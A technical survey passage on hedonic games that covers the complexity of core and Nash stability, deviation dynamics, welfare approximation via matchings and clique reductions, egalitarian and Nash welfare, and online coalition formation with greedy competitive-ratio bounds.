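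Deciding whether a core partition exists is harder still. Gerhard Woeginger proved in 2013 that this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, meaning it is as hard as any problem in that level. Problems in this level ask whether some choice withstands every possible reply, such as a partition that withstands every possible blocking coalition. *Precise Complexity of the Core in Dichotomous and Additive Hedonic Games* (Peters, 2015) extended the result to the strict core. Both versions remain complete for symmetric games in which each agent assigns a non-zero value to at most ten others.

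General-purpose solvers cope with many large NP-complete problems, so Peters expects them to handle Nash stability in many realistic cases. For the core, they would probably have to run exponentially many times. Peters traces this difficulty to the size of blocking coalitions, which can include a large part of the population. Peters also reports, from work by Ohta and colleagues, that a core partition always exists under aversion to enemies, but that if agents may also be neutral toward others, assigning them the value 0, deciding whether one exists is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

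A partition is popular if no other partition would beat it in a majority vote among the agents. Deciding whether one exists is also complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Gilboa (2026), in *Complexity of Strong Popularity in Hedonic Games*, finds that the problem is probably somewhat easier if the partition must strictly beat every other one, because a game can have at most one such partition.

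### Finding a partition that is sure to exist

A proof that a stable partition exists may not provide a practical way to find one. Under appreciation of friends it does, because the proof uses strongly connected components, which standard algorithms find in polynomial time. Under aversion to enemies, the construction in the previous section requires repeatedly finding a largest clique, which is NP-hard. Dimitrov and co-authors showed that finding any core partition in these games is NP-hard, so an efficient alternative is unlikely to exist.

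In a symmetric game, every profitable move raises the potential W, so an algorithm can start from any partition and make such moves until none is left. Gairing and Savani prove that finding a Nash-stable partition is nevertheless complete for PLS (polynomial local search), the class of problems of finding a solution that no small change improves, when improvements are easy to spot. A polynomial-time algorithm for one PLS-complete problem would give one for every problem in the class, and nobody has found such an algorithm. However, finding a Nash-stable partition in these games is unlikely to be NP-hard, because that would imply NP = coNP.

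Brandt and colleagues point out that the result also implies exponentially long sequences of improving moves. These sequences occur only when some values are very large. If all values are whole numbers between −k and k, W can vary by at most k·n(n−1), and each move raises it by at least 1. With 20 agents and values between −10 and 10, the process ends after at most 3,800 moves.

Letting agents veto departures from their coalition makes a stable partition easy to find. In a symmetric game, two agents who like each other and share a coalition can never separate, because each vetoes the other's departure. Suppose that an agent who moves always picks her best permitted option, and chooses to be alone if no coalition gives her positive utility. Whenever she joins others, she likes at least one of them and so can never leave. Each agent moves at most twice, once to be alone and once to join a coalition,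 so the process ends after at most 2n moves, where n is the number of agents.

Letting members veto newcomers does not make a stable partition easy to find, because players can still leave their coalitions without permission. Gairing and Savani prove that finding an individually stable partition of a symmetric game is also PLS-complete. If a move instead requires the consent of more than half of the members who are not indifferent to the mover, in both the coalition being left and the one being joined, improving moves end in polynomial time. The complexity is still unknown when only the coalition being left votes.

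Aziz and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for contractual individual stability that works without symmetry. It picks a leader and places everyone she likes with her. It then adds any remaining agent whom some member likes and no member dislikes, and repeats the procedure with a new leader. An agent who would otherwise lead a new coalition may join an earlier one if she prefers it and all its members are indifferent to her. The leader would block the departure of anyone she likes, and each agent added afterwards has some member who likes her and would block hers. Bullinger and colleagues found and corrected an inaccuracy in this algorithm.

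| | Check a partition | Decide existence in all games | Find one in a symmetric game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash stability | easy | NP-complete | PLS-complete |
| Individual stability | easy | NP-complete | PLS-complete |
| Contractual Nash stability | easy | NP-complete | easy |
| Contractual individual stability | easy | always exists | easy |
| Core | coNP-complete | second-level complete | may not exist |

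### Do agents reach a stable partition by moving?

Agents may also reach a stable partition without a manager. In deviation dynamics, they start from some partition and move one at a time. Each move must benefit the agent who moves and respect any vetoes held by the coalition they leave or the one they join. The process must stop in symmetric games, and in any game where both coalitions have vetoes, because no partition can recur.

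Brandt and colleagues prove that the process is fast in all three classes of friends and enemies if either the coalition an agent joins or the one it leaves can veto the move. In friends-and-enemies games with a veto over newcomers, the corrected potential from the previous section is welfare minus the number of pairs who share a coalition. Each such pair contributes between −3 and 1, so the potential can vary by at most 2n(n−1). Every move raises it by at least 1, so the process stops after at most 2n(n−1) moves, which is 760 for twenty agents.

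In other games the agents may go round in circles. In the ring of five, where each agent values the one before her at 2 and the one after her at 1, the following moves are possible even with a veto over newcomers:

| Move | Partition afterwards |
|---|---|
| start | {1,2}, {3,4}, {5} |
| 1 joins 5 | {5,1}, {2}, {3,4} |
| 3 joins 2 | {5,1}, {2,3}, {4} |
| 5 joins 4 | {4,5}, {2,3}, {1} |
| 2 joins 1 | {1,2}, {4,5}, {3} |
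| 4 joins 3 | {1,2}, {3,4}, {5} |

With each move, the mover's utility rises from 1 to 2 and her new partner's from 0 to 1, while her old partner's falls from 2 to 0. Welfare stays at 6, and after five moves the agents are back in their original partition.

*Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games* (Zech and Bullinger, 2025) shows that, from a given starting partition, it is NP-hard to decide whether some sequence of moves ends in a stable partition, and coNP-hard to decide whether every sequence does. This holds for Nash, individual and contractual Nash stability, and for voting rules unless both coalitions must agree unanimously. The proof uses a game without a stable partition as a component and connects it to a covering puzzle like the one above. Certain agents can leave their coalitions only if the puzzle has a solution. Depending on the construction, these agents then either stop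 the component from cycling forever or start it cycling. For any stability notion of this general type, it is therefore hard to predict whether moves will reach a stable partition once somebody has found a single game that lacks one.

When both coalitions have vetoes, the process must end. Zech and Bullinger study runs that start with everyone alone and therefore end in an individually rational partition, which the algorithm of Aziz and colleagues does not guarantee. If such a run ends with k coalitions, the same partition can be reached in n − k moves. Each final coalition contains exactly one agent who never moved, and the others can join her directly, in the order of their last moves. But finding these n − k moves may require following the original run first, which can take exponentially many moves.

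A run of moves can be long only if some agent likes another who is indifferent to her. Suppose first that no value is 0 and that a lone agent joins a coalition. She likes at least one member, and he must like her too, because otherwise he would have vetoed her. Each now prevents the other from leaving, so every agent moves at most once. If values can be 0, he may be indifferent to her, and she may later leave him for someone else. Zech and Bullinger show how to find a run of at most s^s + n moves, where s is the number of agents who like someone indifferent to them. They leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can always find a partition that is both contractually individually stable and individually rational.

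Agents' preferences may also change as they move. *Causes of Stability in Dynamic Coalition Formation* (2022) considers resentful agents, who place less value on agents that have left them. If agents join only coalitions that they prefer to being alone, this resentment guarantees that the process stops, even without vetoes. For example, in the two-agent game where one agent keeps chasing the other, the pursuer eventually loses interest. If values change for other reasons, a manager may want a new stable partition that is close to the old one. Frank, Novaković and Romen (2026) find in *Stability Under Valuation Updates in Coalition Formation* that this problem is NP-complete for Nash, individual and contractual Nash stability.

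### Sparse games and limits on group size

In a large organization, most people may be indifferent to most others. One can then draw a graph with edges only for non-zero values and look for algorithms that exploit its structure. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. A tree has treewidth 1, and densely connected graphs have high treewidth.

Hanaka and colleagues find that checking the core of a symmetric game is easy if the graph is a tree, but that low treewidth alone is not enough. In the number puzzle above, removing x and y would leave no edges, yet checking the core of such games is coNP-complete when the values may be very large. Limiting each agent's number of neighbours is not enough either, as Peters's result with ten non-zero values shows.

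Limiting both treewidth and the number of neighbours helps. The time to check a partition then grows exponentially with the product of the two limits, but only polynomially with the number of agents. Deciding whether a core partition exists takes double-exponential time in the two limits, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Hanaka and colleagues show that the dependence on treewidth cannot be substantially improved, under a standard assumption about how hard logical puzzles are to solve. Nash stability requires only slightly more than exponential time.

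Another option is to consider only small blocking coalitions, on the grounds that large groups find it hard to organize a departure. For any fixed size limit, an algorithm can check every blocking coalition in polynomial time. Deciding whether some partition withstands them all is then in NP instead of at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, but it is still NP-complete for every limit of three or more.

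A graph can also describe who can communicate. *Hedonic Games with Graph-Restricted Communication* (Igarashi and Elkind, 2016) studies games in which a coalition can form only if its members are connected in the graph without going through outsiders. If the graph has no cycles, an individually stable partition always exists, and an algorithm can build one from the ends of the branches inwards. Deciding whether a Nash stable partition exists is still NP-complete, even when the graph is a star, where every link goes to one central agent.

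Limiting coalition size often makes the problem harder. Bullinger and colleagues show that with an upper limit of two or more, deciding whether a Nash-stable or individually stable partition exists is NP-complete. The same is true of contractual Nash stability when the limit is three or more, but there is a polynomial-time algorithm when the limit is two. Contractual individual stability remains easy under any upper limit.

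Minimum group sizes can also rule out every partition. For example, eight agents cannot be divided into groups of five to seven. If an agent may leave a group even when that makes it too small, some symmetric games with only the values 0 and 1 have no contractually individually stable partition, even when valid partitions exist. If such moves are forbidden, every game that has a valid partition also has a contractually individually stable one.

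Fixing the number of groups can make it hard to find even an individually rational partition, in which every agent has non-negative utility. Without this requirement, putting each agent in its own group always works. *Individual Rationality in Constrained Hedonic Games* (Fioravantes, Gahlawat and colleagues, 2026) proves that deciding whether an individually rational partition into exactly k groups exists is NP-complete for every k of at least two. This holds even for symmetric games in which every non-zero value involves at least one member of a set of 2k agents. If the values are not too large, however, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed size of this set.

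## How much welfare can be secured when all preferences are known?

A manager who can assign people to teams and keep them there may care less about stability than about total welfare. In a symmetric game, any partition of maximum welfare is also Nash stable, but finding one is NP-hard. This section covers how close to the maximum a polynomial-time method can come. It considers only symmetric games, because averaging the two values that each pair of players assign to each other makes any game symmetric without changing the total welfare of any partition. As before, W is the total weight of the edges inside coalitions, which is half the social welfare.

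### Why the optimum is hard to find, even roughly

*Optimal Partitions in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (Aziz, Brandt and Seedig, 2010) proves that maximizing welfare is NP-hard even when all values are small. It stays NP-hard in symmetric games where every value is 1 or −1. A construction in *Welfare Approximation in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (Bullinger, Chatziafratis and Shahkar, 2025) makes the difficulty easy to see by encoding the search for a largest clique in a graph as a game.

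We can build a game from any graph by making each point an agent. Two agents value each other at 0 if an edge joins them and at −1 if not. We also add an agent, z, who values everybody at 1 and whom everybody values at 1. Only pairs that include z create positive value, so the maximum welfare depends on which agents join z's coalition.

1. Suppose that z's coalition contains two agents with no edge between them. Sending one of them away loses the 1 she shares with z and saves at least 1, so W does not fall.
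2. Repeating this step leaves z with a clique, and W is then the number of agents in that clique.
3. Breaking up the coalitions without z cannot lower W either, since they contain no positive values.

The maximum of W is therefore the size of the largest clique, and one can quickly turn a partition with a given W into a clique of at least that size. For example, suppose the graph has points 1, 2, 3 and 4, with an edge between each pair of 1, 2 and 3 and another edge from 3 to 4. With all five agents together, W is 4 − 2 = 2, because agent 4 has no edge to 1 or 2. If agent 4 leaves the coalition, W is 3, the size of the largest clique, {1,2,3}.

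Replacing each mutual value of 0 with a 1 in one direction and a −1 in the other gives a game with only the values 1 and −1. Every partition has the same welfare as before, but the game is no longer symmetric.

Large cliques are hard to find even approximately. David Zuckerman proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a clique with at least 1/n^(1−ε) of the largest possible size, for any fixed ε > 0. The construction extends this limit to welfare, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even 1/n^0.99 of the maximum welfare unless P = NP.

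Flammini, Kodric and Varricchio proved the same limit in 2022 for aversion-to-enemies games, where an enemy counts −n. Their result left open whether the limit depends on such extreme negative values, and the construction above shows that −1 is enough. But the construction needs either neutral agents or one-sided friendships. For symmetric games with only the values 1 and −1, nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can secure a constant fraction of the optimum.

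### Pairing agents secures 1/n

The best general guarantee comes from a matching, a partition in which no coalition has more than two members. Bullinger and Romen (2023) give a short proof in *Online Coalition Formation under Random Arrival or Coalition Dissolution*.

Suppose first that n is even. As in a round-robin tournament, n agents can meet in pairs over n − 1 rounds so that everyone has a partner in every round and each two agents meet exactly once. One agent sits at the centre of a circle, and the others sit evenly spaced around it. In the first round, the central agent meets one agent on the circle, and the rest meet in pairs whose members sit equally far to the left and right of that agent. Each later round uses the same pattern, turned by one more seat.

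Let P be the total weight of all positive edges. Each positive edge occurs in exactly one of the n − 1 rounds, so the positive weight in some round is at least P/(n−1). Keeping the pairs with positive weight from that round and leaving everyone else alone gives a matching with W of at least P/(n−1). No partition can have W above P, so a maximum-weight matching achieves at least 1/(n−1) of the optimum. If n is odd, we add a dummy agent whom everyone values at 0. The schedule then has n rounds, and the guarantee is 1/n.

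In the four-agent example, the three rounds are ab and cd, ac and bd, and ad and bc. Their positive weights are 1, 3 and 3, so P = 7. The best matching, which puts a with either c or d, has a welfare of 6. This is half of the optimal 12 and more than the guaranteed third. The guarantee is tight when every agent values every other agent at 1. For even n, splitting the agents into pairs then gives a total welfare of n, while putting them all in one coalition gives n(n−1).

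Algorithms can find a maximum-weight matching in polynomial time, so the method is practical. By the same lemma, online matching algorithms can also be used to form coalitions. The guarantee is only 1% for a hundred agents, but the hardness result leaves little room for a better one that covers all games. In a particular symmetric game, a manager may do better by starting from the maximum-weight matching and making profitable moves, as when d joins a and c in the four-agent example.

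### Rewarding the separation of enemies

Correlation clustering, a problem from machine learning, looks almost identical but is much easier to approximate. It groups items when some pairs are similar and others dissimilar, so the input is again a graph with positive and negative weights. One common aim is to maximize agreements, the positive weight inside clusters plus the absolute value of the negative weight between them.

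Let P be the total positive weight in the graph and N the absolute value of the total negative weight. A partition's agreements equal W + N, because placing an edge inside a coalition changes both W and the agreements by that edge's weight. Since N is fixed, the same partitions maximize welfare and agreements. However, a partition that is not optimal can achieve a different fraction of the maximum for each. Leaving everyone alone gives agreements of N and putting everyone together gives P, while no partition can exceed P + N, so the better of these two partitions secures at least half of the possible agreements.

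In the four-agent example, P is 7 and N is 6. The optimum scores 12 agreements. Leaving everyone alone scores 6, half as many, but gives a welfare of 0. A partition can therefore approximate the maximum agreement score well without approximating the optimal welfare at all. Bullinger and Romen also mention that polynomial-time algorithms for minimizing disagreements come within a constant factor of the minimum if all weights are 1 or −1, and within a logarithmic factor for general weights.

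Counting separated pairs makes sense for sorting documents, where keeping unrelated ones apart is part of the task. In a hedonic game, an agent gets no utility from anyone outside her group, whether friend or enemy.

### A logarithmic guarantee when likes outweigh dislikes

The two problems come closer together if the values in the game sum to at least 0. Bullinger and colleagues use this to borrow an algorithm from correlation clustering. Let V be the sum of all edge weights, and let Q be the weight inside coalitions minus the weight between them. The weight between coalitions is V − W, so

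Q = W − (V − W) = 2W − V.

Moses Charikar and Anthony Wirth designed a randomized polynomial-time algorithm that divides the agents into two coalitions. On average, it obtains at least a fraction r of the largest Q possible with two coalitions, where r is proportional to 1/log n. Write Q* and W* for the best values with two coalitions. If V is at least 0, then on average

2W = Q + V ≥ r·Q* + V ≥ r·(Q* + V) = 2r·W*.

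The algorithm therefore secures the same fraction r of the best welfare possible with two coalitions. The true optimum may need more than two, but merging its coalitions into two at random loses at most half of its welfare on average. Suppose a fair coin toss decides which of two large coalitions each coalition of an optimal partition joins. All the weight inside the old coalitions stays inside, and each edge between them ends up inside with probability 1/2. If the optimal partition has inside weight W, the average inside weight after merging is W + (V − W)/2 = (W + V)/2, which is at least W/2. Some division into two coalitions does at least as well as this average.

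The condition on V is essential. Suppose that agents 1 and 2 value each other at 1, agents 1 and 3 value each other at −99, and agents 2 and 3 are indifferent to each other. Putting each agent in its own coalition secures none of the welfare, yet it gives Q = 98, against an optimum of 100, because almost all of Q comes from separating agents 1 and 3.

A friends-and-enemies game meets the condition if at least half of all opinions are friendly. The condition is much stricter under aversion to enemies, where a symmetric game with 20 agents meets it only if at most 9 of the 190 pairs are enemies.

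Appreciation of friends allows a better guarantee. Let F be the number of friendly opinions in the game. No partition has welfare above n·F, and putting everyone in one coalition gives n·F minus one for each unfriendly opinion, of which there are fewer than n². If agents have two or more friends on average, F is at least 2n, so the single coalition secures at least half of the optimum. When friendships are sparser, this argument no longer guarantees half. Elkind, Flammini and Varricchio (2025), in *Maximizing the Egalitarian Welfare in Friends and Enemies Games*, report that an earlier algorithm secures almost 1/4 of the optimum in all games with appreciation of friends, and that finding the exact optimum is NP-hard.

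### Random friendships

Hardness results concern the worst possible games, and a typical game may be easier. Bullinger and colleagues test whether it is for aversion-to-enemies games, where the worst case is as bad as it can be. When such a game is symmetric, every coalition in an optimal partition is a clique of friends. If the largest clique has t members, nobody's utility exceeds t − 1, so welfare is at most n(t−1).

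In the first model, any two agents are friends with a fixed probability p, independently of other pairs. A greedy algorithm builds a clique by adding agents who are friends with every current member until no more can be added. It makes the clique a coalition and starts again with the remaining agents. It stops when a clique has fewer than about (log n)/2 members, where n is the number of agents and the logarithm has base 1/p. For 1,024 agents and p = 1/2, this threshold is 5.

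For large n, the algorithm almost certainly places at least two thirds of the agents in cliques of the threshold size, which gives a welfare of at least (n·log n)/4. The largest clique almost certainly has at most 4·log n members, so no partition has a welfare above about 4n·log n. By these rough bounds, the algorithm almost certainly achieves at least about a sixteenth of the optimum, and this fraction does not shrink as n grows. The greedy method does well because all cliques in a random graph are small, so it cannot miss a very large one.

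The second model describes teams that may have only one agent in each role, such as designer or engineer. The agents are divided equally among k roles, where k is small compared with n/log n. Two agents with the same role are always enemies, and two agents with different roles are enemies with probability p.

- If p is at most proportional to 1/k, greedy team building secures a fraction close to 1 − 1/k in large games. Even a nearly complete team then accepts a given outsider with a probability that does not shrink as k grows. Each missing role has many candidates, so almost certainly one of them fits.
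- If p is a constant, large teams are impossible, because no clique has more than a multiple of log n members. The algorithm splits the roles into small batches and builds small teams within each batch. Its welfare is proportional to n, against an optimum of at most a multiple of n·log n, so it secures a fraction of order 1/log n.

A good matching would also achieve the second guarantee, since nearly everyone can find a partner when p is a constant below 1. Bullinger and colleagues extend both results to roles with somewhat unequal numbers of agents. Both models assume that friendships are independent, but in real groups two friends of the same person are often friends with each other. The results don't cover how well the greedy methods do in such groups.

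### The worst-off agent and the product of utilities

Total utility can be high even when some agent is badly off. Two other measures give such agents more weight. Egalitarian welfare is the utility of the worst-off agent, and Nash welfare is the geometric mean of all utilities. Nash welfare makes sense only if no utility is negative, and it is 0 if any agent has utility 0.

The three measures can favour three different partitions. Consider an aversion-to-enemies game in which agents 1 to 5 are all mutual friends, and agent 6 is a mutual friend of 4 and 5 only:

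| Partition | Total | Worst-off agent | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3,4,5}, {6} | **20** | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2,3,4}, {5,6} | 14 | 1 | **2.08** |
| {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} | 12 | **2** | 2 |

The bold numbers are the highest that any partition achieves. Maximizing Nash welfare rules out leaving agent 6 alone, but groups of four and two still have higher Nash welfare than two groups of three. More generally, Pagano and Schlenga prove that under aversion to enemies, Nash welfare never falls when an agent moves from a clique of three or more to one that is at least as large, as long as the result is still a clique.

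Under aversion to enemies, both measures are positive only if every agent is in a coalition of at least two mutual friends. Any such coalition splits into pairs and at most one triangle, so it is enough to check whether disjoint pairs and triangles of mutual friends can cover all agents. A known polynomial-time algorithm finds such a cover if one exists. Every agent then has a utility of at least 1, and no agent can have more than n − 1, so the cover achieves at least 1/(n−1) of the optimum for either measure.

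Elkind and colleagues show that for the worst-off agent this is nearly the best possible. They start from the problem of covering a graph with as few cliques as possible, which is as hard to approximate as finding a large clique. They add as many new agents to the graph as it has points, and make each new agent friends with everybody. If k cliques cover the original graph, the new agents can spread evenly over them, so each clique receives more new agents when k is smaller. A partition that is good for the worst-off agent therefore gives a cover with few cliques.

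Under appreciation of friends, the worst-off agent is easier to help. Let f be the smallest number of friends that any agent has. An agent with f friends gets at most n·f in any partition, and gets (n+1)·f − (n−1) in the coalition of all agents. For f = 2 this is n + 3, more than half the upper bound of 2n, but for f = 1 it is only 2, against an upper bound of n. Elkind and colleagues use a slightly finer partition, which separates groups with no friendships between them, but its guarantees are the same.

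The weak case occurs, for example, when 100 agents form 50 pairs of mutual friends, the pairs are arranged in a ring, and one member of each pair also counts a member of the next pair as a friend. The ring connects everybody, so the algorithm puts all 100 agents together, and those with one friend get 100 − 98 = 2. In separate pairs, everybody would get 100.

If all friendships are mutual, a more careful algorithm again secures more than half. It first places the agents who have only one friend, since they get nothing unless they are with that friend. If some friendships are not mutual, a randomized algorithm gives each agent an expected utility of more than half the optimum. This guarantee is weaker because some agent may get nothing in any single draw.

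Finding the exact optimum for the worst-off agent is NP-hard even when all friendships are mutual. The proof starts from the problem of dividing a graph into triangles. Each point of the graph becomes four agents, one of whom, z, is a friend of the other three and of nobody else. Each edge becomes three friendships, which link the three other agents of one point with their counterparts at the other. The problem is then to find a partition in which everybody has at least three friends and at most eight enemies in their coalition. Since z needs all three of her friends, the four agents of a point stay together, and the limit on enemies allows the agents of at most three points in each coalition. Each of z's friends needs two more friends from other points, so the three points must form a triangle.

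For Nash welfare, the known limits are far from the known guarantees. Pagano and Schlenga prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can secure more than about 0.99992 of the optimum in general games unless P = NP. Even this proof uses games with two different positive values and neutral agents, which the classes of friends and enemies exclude. The table shows what polynomial-time methods can secure in those classes:

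| Measure | Aversion to enemies | Appreciation of friends |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1/n; little better is possible | almost 1/4; optimum NP-hard |
| Worst-off agent | 1/(n−1); little better is possible | 2/n, or over 1/2 if friendships are mutual; optimum NP-hard |
| Geometric mean | 1/(n−1); optimum NP-hard | 1/(2n) if friendships are mutual; hardness unknown |

Under aversion to enemies, maximizing Nash welfare is easy when at most two coalitions are allowed, because it amounts to colouring the graph of enemies with two colours. When the limit is three or more, even deciding whether everyone can have positive utility is NP-complete.

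Helping the worst-off agent can also greatly reduce total welfare. Waxman, Kraus and Hazon (2020), in *On Maximizing Egalitarian Value in K-coalitional Hedonic Games*, study games without negative values in which the manager must form exactly k groups, as a school does with its classes. In their example, n agents sit in a circle and each values the next k agents, its friends, at 1. The only way to give everybody a friend is to put every k-th agent in the same group, and then each has exactly one. Cutting the circle into k arcs instead gives most agents k friends, but leaves the last agent of each arc with none. With 1,000 agents and 10 groups, total welfare is 1,000 in the first grouping and 9,450 in the second. For larger k, the first total can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the second. The loss was less severe on preferences stated by students at three schools, where a search method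 that put the worst-off student first and the average second still achieved a relatively high average.

In a symmetric game, any partition with positive Nash welfare is contractually Nash stable, however far it is from the optimum. Every agent in such a partition has positive utility, so she has at least one companion she likes, who likes her too and vetoes her departure. Positive total welfare does not guarantee this stability. Positive egalitarian welfare, the utility of the worst-off agent, does guarantee it, because every agent then has positive utility.

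The guarantee does not cover individual stability. In the six-agent game, the partition with the highest Nash welfare is {1,2,3,4}, {5,6}. Agent 5 would rather join the group of four, and all its members would welcome her. She stays only because agent 6 can veto her departure.

### What Pareto optimality and stability cost

*Price of Pareto Optimality in Hedonic Games* (Elkind, Fanelli and Flammini, 2016) examines how much welfare a society can lose if it refuses any change that would harm one of its members. Such a society may get stuck at any Pareto-optimal partition, so the paper compares the welfare of the worst such partition with the maximum possible welfare.

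Every Pareto-optimal partition maximises welfare if no value is negative, or if the game is symmetric and its non-zero values form a graph without cycles. In the first case, if i values j positively and they are in different coalitions, merging the two coalitions helps i and harms nobody. A Pareto-optimal partition therefore has all positive values inside its coalitions. In the second case, one can bring together or separate the two ends of any edge without changing which other edges lie inside coalitions. A Pareto-optimal partition therefore has every positive edge inside a coalition and every negative edge between coalitions.

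The guarantee fails once a single cycle is allowed. Suppose agent 1 has a mutual value of 1 with both 2 and 3, who value each other at −3. Putting all three in one coalition is Pareto optimal, because agent 1 gets 2 there and less in any other partition. But the welfare is −2, whereas pairing 1 with 2 would give 2. Also requiring individual rationality rules out negative welfare, but it still doesn't guarantee any fixed fraction of the maximum, as the four-agent example with large values showed.

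This matters because Pareto-optimal partitions are often easy to find. Aziz, Brandt and Seedig gave a polynomial-time algorithm for strict games, and *Pareto-Optimality in Cardinal Hedonic Games* (Bullinger, 2020) extended this kind of result to more games, including all symmetric ones. Neither result guarantees any level of welfare. Finding a partition that is both Pareto-optimal and individually rational is NP-hard, at least when values can be large numbers.

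If the partition must be stable, the welfare that can be secured depends on whether the manager can choose among the stable partitions. In a symmetric game, the best Nash-stable partition achieves the maximum welfare, but the worst can achieve almost none of it. Let p and q value each other at 1, as do r and s. Let p and r value each other at 100, p and s at −100, q and r at −100, and q and s at 0. In the partition {p,q}, {r,s}, agent p would get 100 − 100 = 0 by joining the other pair, which is less than her current 1. The same holds for r, and q and s would do far worse by moving. The partition is therefore Nash stable with a welfare of 4, although pairing p with r would give those two agents a total of 200. Agents who start from a maximum-weight matching and then make profitable moves avoid such large losses, since they keep at least 1/n of the maximum welfare.

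Without symmetry, even the best stable partition can have far less than the maximum welfare. If agent 1 values agent 2 at 100 and agent 2 values agent 1 at −1, their welfare together is 99. But agent 2 would leave, so the only individually stable partition separates them and has a welfare of 0. The loss is smaller for the three employees, where the best individually stable partition pairs Jonas with Mara and has a welfare of 4 out of a possible 5. Requiring only contractual individual stability never lowers the achievable welfare, because every welfare-maximizing partition satisfies it.

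Requiring core stability can reduce welfare even in symmetric games. In the first game with p, q, r and s, p and q value each other at 2, as do r and s, while p and r value each other at 3. Every core partition pairs p with r and so achieves 3/4 of the optimal welfare. As the value between p and r falls towards 2, they still prefer each other to q and s, and the fraction falls towards 1/2.

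## How much welfare can be guaranteed when agents arrive in the worst possible order?

A company usually hires people over time, so it has to assign each new employee to a team before it knows who will come later, and moving people afterwards may be expensive. In the previous section, the manager knew every agent's values, and the obstacle was computing time. Here the obstacle is missing information, which unlimited computing power would not remove.

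### The online model

*On the Online Coalition Structure Generation Problem* (Flammini, Monaco and colleagues, 2021) studies agents who arrive one at a time. When an agent arrives, the algorithm learns the values between her and the agents already present. It must immediately put her into an existing coalition or a new one, and it can never move her. It does not know how many agents are still to come. Examples include online games that assign players to rooms until the game ends, and a research institute that assigns new researchers to departments.

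An algorithm's competitive ratio compares the welfare it achieves with the welfare a manager could achieve by knowing all the agents in advance, in the worst case over all games and orders of arrival. Computer scientists often picture an adversary who chooses the game and the order to make the algorithm do as badly as possible. A deterministic algorithm always makes the same choice in the same situation, so the adversary can predict everything it will do.

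Only total welfare matters here, so we can again average the two values of each pair and treat every game as symmetric. The weight W of a partition is half its welfare. Let R be the ratio of the largest absolute value in the game to the smallest nonzero one. We can rescale the values so that the nonzero absolute values range from 1 to R. We have to compute R and rescale after averaging, because averaging can make R much larger. For example, if one agent values another at 5 and the other values her at −4.8, their average is only 0.1.

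Any guarantee depends on additive separability. Flammini and colleagues show this with three agents and coalitions that may have arbitrary values. Agents 1 and 2 arrive first and are worth nothing, alone or together. When agent 3 arrives, the only coalition with any value is {1,3} if the algorithm has put the first two together, and {1,2,3} if it has kept them apart. The algorithm ends up with 0 in both cases.

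### Greedy placement

The natural method is the greedy algorithm. It puts each newcomer into the existing coalition where she increases the weight most, or starts a new coalition for her if she would increase it by less than 1 in every existing one. The increase equals her own utility, so if she joins an existing coalition, it is her favourite among those available when she arrives.

The result can depend heavily on the order. In the four-agent example, where ab = 1, ac = ad = 3, bc = bd = −3 and cd = 0, two orders lead to opposite extremes:

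| Arrival | Order a, b, c, d | Order a, c, d, b |
|---|---|---|
| first | a starts alone | a starts alone |
| second | b joins a and gets 1 | c joins a and gets 3 |
| third | c would get 3 − 3 = 0 with a and b, so she stays alone | d joins a and c and gets 3 |
| fourth | d would also get 0 everywhere, so she stays alone | b would get 1 − 3 − 3 = −5, so she stays alone |
| Welfare | 2 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

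In the first order, the algorithm pairs a with b for a gain of 1. Agent b then takes the place in a's coalition that c and d need.

### A limit for every deterministic algorithm

In the order a, b, c, d, the greedy algorithm could have avoided its mistake by keeping b apart from a, but it would then have achieved no welfare if no one else had arrived. Flammini and colleagues base a proof on this dilemma.

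1. Two agents, v and w, arrive and value each other at 1.
2. If the algorithm keeps them apart, nobody else arrives. The algorithm has 0 and the optimum is 1, so it secures none of the welfare.
3. If the algorithm puts them together, n − 2 more agents arrive. Each values v at R, w at −R and everyone else at 0.
4. A newcomer who joins v and w adds R − R = 0. She also adds 0 anywhere else, so the weight stays at 1.
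5. The best partition leaves w alone and puts everybody else with v, for a weight of R(n−2).

Therefore, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee more than 1/(R(n−2)) of the optimum. In the four-agent example, R = 3 and n = 4, so the bound is 1/6. Greedy achieves exactly this fraction when the agents arrive in the order a, b, c, d, because c and d are newcomers of the kind described in step 3.

For 20 agents and values between 1 and 10 in size, the limit is 1/180. A manager who knows the whole game can guarantee at least 1/19 with a maximum-weight matching, however widely the values vary. If R has no upper limit, no deterministic online algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction, even with three agents. Bullinger and Romen show that the guarantee no longer depends on R if agents arrive in random order or if the algorithm may dissolve coalitions.

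*Coalitions on the Fly in Cooperative Games* (Zhang, Saha and colleagues, 2025) analyses a related model in which the range of values also limits the welfare that can be guaranteed. Newcomers choose their own coalitions, and a planner decides only how the members of each coalition share the value they create. Suppose the most valuable coalition can be worth m times as much as the least valuable one, where m is at least 3. If the planner may not revise earlier payments, no sharing rule can guarantee more than 3/m of the optimum.

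### Why greedy is close to the best possible

The greedy algorithm nearly reaches this limit. The proof counts how many pairs of agents can like each other when greedy has formed c coalitions.

1. Every agent either opened a coalition or joined one. The n − c agents who joined each added at least 1, so greedy's weight is at least n − c.
2. Take any two of the final coalitions. The agent who opened the later one could have joined the other. If she had liked everyone in it at the time, she would have added at least 1 there and greedy would have placed her there. So at least one pair of agents, with one from each coalition, has a value of 0 or less.
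3. There are c(c−1)/2 pairs of coalitions, so at least that many pairs of agents do not like each other. This leaves at most n(n−1)/2 − c(c−1)/2 pairs with a positive value, which equals (n−c)(n+c−1)/2.
4. Each of those pairs is worth at most R, so the optimum is at most R(n−c)(n+c−1)/2.

Dividing the first bound by the last shows that greedy achieves at least 2/(R(n+c−1)) of the optimum. If everyone ends up alone, no two agents like each other, so the optimum is also 0. Otherwise c is at most n − 1, so the fraction is at least 1/(R(n−1)). When c is at most n − 3, the fraction is at least 1/(R(n−2)), which matches the limit for deterministic algorithms.

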